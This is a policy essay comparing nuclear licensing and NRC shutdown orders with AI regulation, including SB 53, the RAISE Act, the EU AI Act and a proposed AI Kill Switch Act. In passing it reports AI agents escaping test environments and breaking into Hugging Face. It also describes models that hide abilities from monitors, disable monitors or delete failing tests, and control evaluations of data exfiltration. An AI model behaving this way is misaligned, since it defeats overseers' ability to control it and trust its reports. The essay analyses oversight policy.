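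Reviewers look for anything that could defeat several levels of protection at once. In 2009 British, French and Finnish regulators objected that the computers controlling a new French reactor, the EPR, were too closely connected to the computers meant to protect it. For the British version, the designers added a backup system that used no computers.

NRC specialists review each chapter of an application, send questions and repeat some of the calculations. An independent committee of reactor experts advises them, and opponents can ask for a hearing. The NRC grants the licence if it finds "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, a looser standard than proof.

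An operating licence lasts 40 years, with extensions of 20 years at a time, and it limits how the operator may run the plant. If an emergency diesel generator breaks down, for example, staff at a typical plant have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting down the reactor. The operator can make small changes to the plant on its own, but it needs the NRC's approval for any change that raises the risk more than minimally. Everyone who works at the reactor's controls needs a personal licence. The NRC also stations inspectors at every plant.

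### How engineers put a number on a meltdown

The list of design-basis accidents does not show how likely each one is, or what follows if more equipment fails than the designer assumed, so engineers estimate both using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that disturbs the plant, such as a loss of grid power, and draw an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. To find the chance that a system fails, engineers trace its failure back to combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors. The failure rates of the parts come from years of tests and breakdowns at many plants.

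Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 25 years and has two diesel generators that each fail 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 1 out of 2,500 power losses. Suppose also that in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. This sequence of failures then damages the core once every 625,000 years (25 × 2,500 × 10).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel or a flood like the one the tsunami caused at Fukushima. The same path then leads to core damage about once in 180,000 years, more than three times as often as before, even though each generator fails no more often.

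Engineers add up the probabilities of all the paths to core damage they can find to get a total for the plant. The first full study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975, estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC later adopted a benchmark of once in 10,000 reactor-years as a stand-in for a broader goal, that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. The NRC uses the benchmark to judge plants and proposed changes but does not treat it as a legal limit.

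About 440 reactors are running worldwide. If each just met the benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, the world could expect one event about every 23 years. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which at that rate would produce two events. There have been three accidents, which damaged five reactors, three of them at Fukushima.

Three accidents are weak evidence against the benchmark, because chance would produce three or more about a third of the time if the true average were two. The record looks worse if one adds smaller accidents in which part of the fuel melted, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France. The record also covers reactors worldwide, including Soviet ones the NRC would never have licensed.

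Designers of the newest reactors calculate less than one core-damage event per million reactor-years. Operating experience cannot confirm this figure, since 440 reactors would have to run for more than 2,000 years before anyone could expect one event. Anyone who trusts it has to rely on data about how often pumps and valves fail, and on a belief that the engineers have not left out an important path to core damage.

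### Detailed rules or a safety case

The NRC writes detailed requirements, and an applicant mostly has to show that it meets them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation leaves more to the operator. It attaches the same 36 conditions to every nuclear site licence, many of which simply require the operator to make adequate arrangements for things such as training or maintenance. The operator explains in a safety case why its arrangements are good enough. The regulator's specialists then challenge the argument and can hold up the next stage of the project until they are satisfied.

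British law also requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A court ruled in 1949, after a coal miner's death, that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a new valve costs £2 million and would prevent harm worth £500,000, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would rule it out. But official guidance suggests that for the most serious hazards, a cost can be up to ten times the benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate. The valve costs only four times the benefit, so the operator would probably have to fit it.

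The British approach looks like the better fit for AI, because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for a technology that may change before they take effect. But it works only if someone can spot a bad argument. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009.

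### Three proposals for AI

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the closest AI equivalent of a reactor licence. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in general tasks. Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence before using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. To get one, it would submit plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down.

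A second licence would apply to data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and their owners would have to track their chips and check who their customers are. This threshold is low enough that about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, can reach it, and they would need more than three years at full speed to train a model that takes 10^25 operations. A developer building an application on a licensed model would need a third licence and have to declare the application's purpose. The British version of the plan would also forbid developing or deploying a system without a robust safety case for its dangerous capabilities.

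Like a reactor licence, the training licence would take effect before the dangerous system exists. However, a reactor designer can calculate how steel and water will behave before construction, whereas an AI developer cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A regulator deciding on a training licence would therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's plans, security and past conduct. Evidence about the model itself would become available only during training, so the regulator would need to make further decisions as training proceeds.

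In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

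Unlike a licensing system, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests went badly. The ban on deployment would cover only giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could still use a model internally. The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. Congress has not passed the bill.

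A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. They describe their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist. The report described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

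Like nuclear law, the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid an activity until the state allows it. Its weak point is its definition of the superintelligence it would ban, which includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably fit that definition. Nuclear licensing has little trouble of this kind because a chain reaction is easy to define and measure.

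### What the law required by December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 53 mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to a summary by the California State Assembly, a developer must also follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek penalties if it does not.

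SB 53 resembles British nuclear law in that the company writes down how it will keep its system safe and then has to do what it wrote. But a British operator also needs the regulator to accept its safety case, while a developer under SB 53 can publish a weak framework, follow it and release its model without anyone's consent.

Supporters of SB 53 see this as a sensible first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

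New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state. They register by filing information, and the state does not first have to find their models safe. The version enacted in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. The legislature later replaced that version with text much closer to California's law. Illinois has passed a similar law.

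The California and New York laws both keep incident reports out of public records, whereas the NRC publishes most of the reports it receives from nuclear plants. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar break-in might not count on that ground. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must report many near misses, some within an hour.

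California's governor has noticed the gap. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials whether the definition should cover the recent losses of control. It also asked about placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, much as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The wording of the bill will determine whether a developer that failed the tests could still go ahead.

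The European Union's AI Act is stricter, but it does not require permission for general-purpose models either. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, have had to notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can order a model off the market. An outside body must check some products that contain AI, such as many medical devices, before anyone can sell them. That check covers the device and its medical purpose, but not everything else the underlying model can do.

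So none of these laws requires a frontier developer to get the state's permission before it trains or releases a general-purpose model.

### Khlaaf's objection

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article for TIME, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) doubts that developers could meet the standard that some of them have asked for, even if a legislature required it. Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report with Guerra, regards the risk of extinction from AI as hypothetical and unproven. Her objection is that safety engineers need to know what a system is for, how it can fail in that use and how often it does, and developers of general-purpose models cannot supply this information.

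Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of a whole plant from the reliability of its parts. Engineers can include a diesel generator in this calculation because it has one function, and staff test it regularly and record the results. They cannot assess a language model this way, because it has no fixed function and its billions of weights do not have failure rates of their own. Using a second copy of the model to check the first is also an unreliable safeguard, because both copies have the same weights and may make the same mistake, just as bad fuel from a shared tank can stop two generators.

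Khlaaf and Guerra defend licensing for reactors. On this view, holding AI to a nuclear standard would be worthwhile, but today's general-purpose models would fail it.

American regulators licensed dozens of reactors before the first full risk assessment in 1975, so a licensing system does not need measured failure rates. The regulators made up for what they did not know by requiring large safety margins, strong containment and distance from cities. They could do this because they knew what had to be contained, and physics limited how much heat and radioactive material a reactor could release. An AI regulator would have to rely on barriers such as cutting a model off from outside networks, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can get through them.

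Another reply is to license the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a related case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), although they argued for regulation in general, not for licences. A regulator could examine a developer's security, staff, monitoring and record of handling incidents without knowing everything its models can do. Nuclear regulators also judge the organisation, and Britain's will refuse a licence to a company without enough competent staff. Licensing the company would address much of what David Robinson complained about at OpenAI. But it would not show that any particular model was safe, and nuclear regulators always examine the reactor too.

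Limiting the permitted uses would address Khlaaf's point more directly. She suggested something similar in a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, proposing a method borrowed from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A model licensed only to sort patients' messages has a limited number of ways to go wrong, and a hospital can count the errors. ControlAI's application licence would limit uses in this way.

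A model licensed only for certain uses still has its other abilities. A user may get it to do something the licence does not cover, and a thief who copies the weights will ignore the licence. Limiting uses also would not help during testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

The last reply accepts the objection and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so nobody may run a model until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Nuclear law works this way, and so would the affirmative safety that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose. The position is consistent, but if no developer can meet the standard, the licence amounts to a ban. Critics of licensing such as Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that, while someone who fears a catastrophe may want it.

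### What developers have been able to show

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments for a frontier model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. For future systems, the developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

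Inability is the easiest of these to test. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), which examined whether models could get around human oversight unnoticed and whether they understood their own circumstances well enough to try. None of the models reached a worrying level, so the researchers could argue that those models were very unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming. But this kind of argument doesn't carry over to more capable models. By November 2026 the Governor of California could point to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The developer of such a model can't argue that it is unable to hack.

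The argument from outside controls comes closest to nuclear practice. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues imagined an AI agent working inside an AI company and asked whether it could smuggle out sensitive data. Testers would build versions of the agent that tried to do so, and count how often the company's controls failed to stop them. This defines the use and the failure, and measures the failure rate, as Khlaaf asks. The result holds only if the testers are at least as good at smuggling as the real agent, and if the controls work as well in daily use as in the test. The case also covers only one kind of harm in one workplace, and it is a sketch about a hypothetical system.

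AI developers have an advantage over reactor designers because they can run millions of tests. If a model passes three million independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in a million (three divided by the number of tests). A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail up to a thousand times daily. The calculation also assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, which Robinson doubts.

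Anthropic has published some of the fullest arguments about real models. In a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, the company considered whether the model might sabotage its work or otherwise act against its developers in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no lasting harmful goals, that the model would struggle to hide such goals if it had them, and that monitoring would catch much of what it tried. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

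The safeguards in these reports resemble defence in depth, but they may not be independent of each other. A model that was good at deception could both pass the tests for harmful goals and evade the monitors, much as one flood can disable two generators. Anthropic did not calculate how likely that was. It described the overall risk as very low but not negligible, and the NRC would ask a reactor applicant today for the numbers behind such a description.

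## Who has the power to order a shutdown?

The NRC can order an American nuclear plant to shut down if the plant's safety case proves wrong or the operator stops following it, without waiting for an accident or a court's permission. American law gives no official a similar power designed for AI. In June 2026 the government nevertheless forced two of Anthropic's models offline, apparently by using export law, and a bill in Congress would give it a more direct way to do so.

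### How the NRC stops a reactor

Most shutdowns need no order. Protective equipment stops the chain reaction automatically, or the operator shuts the reactor down because its licence requires this when important equipment fails. The NRC needs to issue an order only when an operator wants to keep the reactor running and the NRC disagrees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets its authority from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 161 lets the NRC issue orders to protect health and safety. Section 186 lets it revoke a licence if it learns something that would have justified refusing the licence, and in extreme cases it may enter a plant and run it. Section 189 gives anyone whose interests are at stake the right to ask for a hearing.

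The procedure is set out in 10 CFR 2.202. The NRC sends the licensee a written order describing a violation or hazardous condition and what the licensee must do about it. The licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath and ask for a hearing. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee must then comply before it can contest the order.

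It can also ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect before the full hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), a proposal that the agency later largely adopted, explained the test for such a request. The NRC's staff need "adequate evidence", meaning trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to think the order necessary. The proposal compared this to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Staff do not have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. The NRC expected a ruling on the request within about 15 days.

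The full hearing can take much longer. In January 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an immediately effective order barring a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio from nuclear work for five years. A hearing board overturned the order in 2009, when he had already served most of the ban (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2015).

The NRC can order a shutdown even if nothing has gone wrong at a plant. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, it ordered five reactors to shut down because a computer program had underestimated how much an earthquake would strain their pipes.

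### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, a regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the plant to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling, according to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). Investigators had found that operators and shift supervisors had slept or neglected their duties from time to time for at least five months, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Their managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had played video games and at times left the control room area unattended.

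Victor Stello, the NRC's senior staff official, signed the shutdown order himself, although no equipment had failed and no radiation had escaped. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes Stello as writing that he could not find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. An applicant has to provide the same assurance to get a licence, so once Stello no longer had it, he could order the shutdown without proving that an accident was likely.

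Philadelphia Electric had to give the NRC a detailed plan for following its rules before it could ask to restart either unit. According to an NRC memo of March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, the company replaced managers at every level from the shift to the chief executive, hired about half of the new ones from outside, and began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. The inspectors saw no significant obstacle to a restart, though they warned that employees' attitudes would take longer to change. Unit 2 stayed shut until May 1989 and Unit 3 until December. The NRC also proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then a record, but the company almost certainly lost far more from the roughly two years in which Peach Bottom produced no electricity.

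The NRC was more lenient twenty years later. When it heard in March 2007 that armed guards at the same plant were sleeping on duty, it wrote to the owner, who replied that the guards were attentive. In September a television station broadcast videos of them asleep. The NRC did not shut down the reactors or fine the owner. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the NRC must have been too strict in one case or too lax in the other. A sleeping guard is arguably less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, but the two cases show how much discretion the law gives the regulator.

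### Davis-Besse, 2001

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at plants like Davis-Besse. A badly cracked tube could break off and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked plants that had not yet checked their tubes to do so by the end of the year.

FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. FirstEnergy then agreed to shut down on 16 February, and the NRC shelved the order.

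In March workers found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked from the cracked tubes and collected on top of the vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

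People involved disagreed about how the NRC had reached its decision. In Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an NRC official said that the December deadline had never been a legal requirement, and denied that managers had overridden their engineers. CBS News reported that three consultants to the GAO found that the reasons for the delay "lacked credibility". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) objected that the GAO's draft report was unbalanced, but the NRC's inspector general had already concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. FirstEnergy also admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information to keep the plant running past December.

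The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not need a formal order to keep Davis-Besse closed once the hole was found. FirstEnergy had already stopped the reactor, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station NRC Augmented Inspection Team* (2002) records that a letter of 13 March made restart depend on the NRC's approval. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC had all the legal power it needed in 2001, but it lacked direct evidence of the damage because nobody could examine the lid without stopping the reactor. The company controlled most of the other evidence. An AI regulator in this position could test a copy of a suspect model while the original stayed in service, so it would not have to order a shutdown to find out whether one was necessary. It would still depend on the developer for the copy, the records of how people had used the model, and any internal reports of trouble.

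### Anthropic's two models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

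The government had not published its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought it was probably relying on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Those rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public comment. Rozenshtein found the theory plausible for sharing model weights, but much less clear for letting customers send questions to a model on Anthropic's computers without receiving its weights.

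The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other companies' public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

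The letter worked faster than the NRC's order at Peach Bottom, but Anthropic had much less protection than Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. In the Peach Bottom case, the NRC had published its findings, its legal test and the conditions for restart. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write proper standards and define a process for doing so.

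### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would provide such a process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
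- It offers the technology to others through an online service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. It would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

An incident would count if it was one of four kinds. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is the system hiding an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or could shut it down. The fourth is a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example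 by disabling a monitor or gaining access to its own weights. None would count if it happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its faults.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to it. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. When writing rules for companies, the Secretary would also have to consider a wider set of graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the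 order, and officials would verify its compliance.

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

| | NRC order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
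| Trigger | A violation or hazardous condition; no accident needed | One of four kinds of incident, outside structured testing |
| Decider | The NRC, often through its senior staff | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Speed | Can take effect at once; Peach Bottom had 36 hours | "As soon as practicable" after the order; the company has 15 days to report the incident |
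| Appeal | Request for a hearing, normally within 20 days, and an early challenge to immediate effect; then the courts | Reconsideration within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to $100,000 a day for each violation in the statute, since raised for inflation; possible loss of the licence | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million a day for other violations |
| Restart | The NRC approves it once the operator has met its conditions | No procedure |

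How well the fines deter a company depends on its revenue. A company earning $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would soon ruin it. One earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day and could pay the fine for some time while defying the order. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order. The NRC relies less on fines because running a reactor without permission is illegal, whereas AI developers have no licence that could be revoked.

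The bill's lack of a restart procedure would matter as soon as the Secretary ordered a shutdown. If a developer found and repaired the fault three months later, the deadlines for reconsideration and appeal would have passed. The order would not expire automatically, and the bill does not specify what evidence should end it. Philadelphia Electric, by contrast, knew it had to produce a plan and satisfy the inspectors.

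At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be better able to promote it then, because he will become the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party will control.

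### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the problems behind both that incident and the dispute over Anthropic's models. But a draft with nearly complete definitions is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and those definitions fit the break-in poorly.

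The incident began in a test of the agents' hacking skills, and the bill excludes events in structured testing. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers, because the exclusion covers red-teaming only "in a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI's lawyers would argue that the agents were still doing the assigned test.

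The bill also may not cover unreleased models. Roll Call reports that the agents ran on a combination of one of OpenAI's GPT models and a model that the company had not released. An unreleased model has no customers and earns nothing, so the bill could be read narrowly to exclude it. The text also supports a broader reading, under which OpenAI would qualify because of the models it already sells and would have to be able to shut down any of its large systems. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a start-up that had no sales, even if it had spent a billion dollars training a model for its own use.

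The Secretary could fix part of this without Congress, because the bill lets the Secretary revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year. But the Secretary can't revise the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing. The exclusion is useful because developers are supposed to find dangerous behaviour in tests, and they might test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. A narrower exclusion could cover only tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

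The bill would also allow an order only after an incident, whereas the NRC can act on a dangerous condition. The bill counts a model disabling its monitor as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so in practice the Secretary could still act on many near misses. But the Secretary could not act if outside testers found that a model already on sale could help someone make a biological weapon, a discovery similar to that of the faulty earthquake calculations in 1979. The bill also does not clearly cover the problem the government said it had found in Fable 5, which was a weakness that a person could exploit rather than something the model had done on its own.

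### Vague terms and political misuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) write that lawmakers want kill switches, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but defines what can be shut off and when much more loosely.

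The definition of a loss of control covers any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If a programmer tells an AI agent to fix software that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the company might have to report it. If such things happen every day, the Secretary could nearly always find an incident to base an order on. It is also unclear what a shutdown would cover. An order against a model could stop thousands of products that other companies have built on it, including some that had worked safely.

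Supporters of the bill can point out that an order must be proportionate, and that a court could overturn one that closed a whole service because of a deleted test. The NRC's standard is also loose, since "reasonable assurance" has no exact meaning. But decades of detailed rules, inspections and past decisions help operators predict how the NRC will apply it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would start with none of these.

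A vague standard is more dangerous if the official who applies it has political reasons to favour or punish a company. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three from one party, although Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the White House has weakened its independence. The president chooses the Secretary of Homeland Security and can dismiss them at any time. The June letter gives some grounds for concern. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. The government may still have been right about the danger.

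The same episode is also the best argument for a statute. Officials have already shown that they can take a model offline, and the bill would add a report to Congress, a deadline for reconsideration and a clear route to court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The bill doesn't require an outside assessment. It also leaves export law unchanged, so the government could still avoid the new procedure by sending another letter.

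Congress could reduce these risks by borrowing more from nuclear procedure. It could require written findings based on adequate evidence, a quick ruling by an independent technical panel, and restart conditions in every order. It could also make orders expire unless the Secretary renewed them. These rules would not prevent all abuse, but they would make a weak or politically motivated order harder to maintain.

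Other opponents worry more about the disruption a shutdown would cause. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken America's lead in AI. The bill requires the Secretary to consider such disruption when writing the rules, and it mentions backup systems and earlier versions of a model. Nuclear regulators have less of this problem because grid operators keep spare capacity ready in case a large power station suddenly stops, so the NRC could close Peach Bottom without blacking out Philadelphia. No similar rule requires a hospital or a bank to keep a substitute for its AI supplier, and a regulator may hesitate to stop a model on which many of them depend.

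### The European Commission and the courts

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can investigate a general-purpose model before any incident occurs. It can demand documents from the developer and test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. If testing raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can make the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering any of these measures, it may hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises instead.

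The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the largest daily fine in the American bill. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions.

These powers mainly cover the European market. A developer that withdrew a model there could keep selling it elsewhere and using it internally, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The Commission would therefore have had trouble using these powers against the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The NRC's order, by contrast, stopped the reactor itself, regardless of who bought its electricity.

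A successful lawsuit could reach further, to models that no customer has used. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

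Such a ruling would be difficult to get. California judges can order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private claimants must show that they lost money or property because of it. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023 by accepting that resources spent countering a practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that building a frontier model is unfair, although no legislature has forbidden it. They could ask for a temporary order while the case was pending, but they would need to show that they were likely to win and that letting the work continue would do more harm than pausing it. By contrast, a licensee that contests an NRC shutdown order must keep its plant shut in the meantime.

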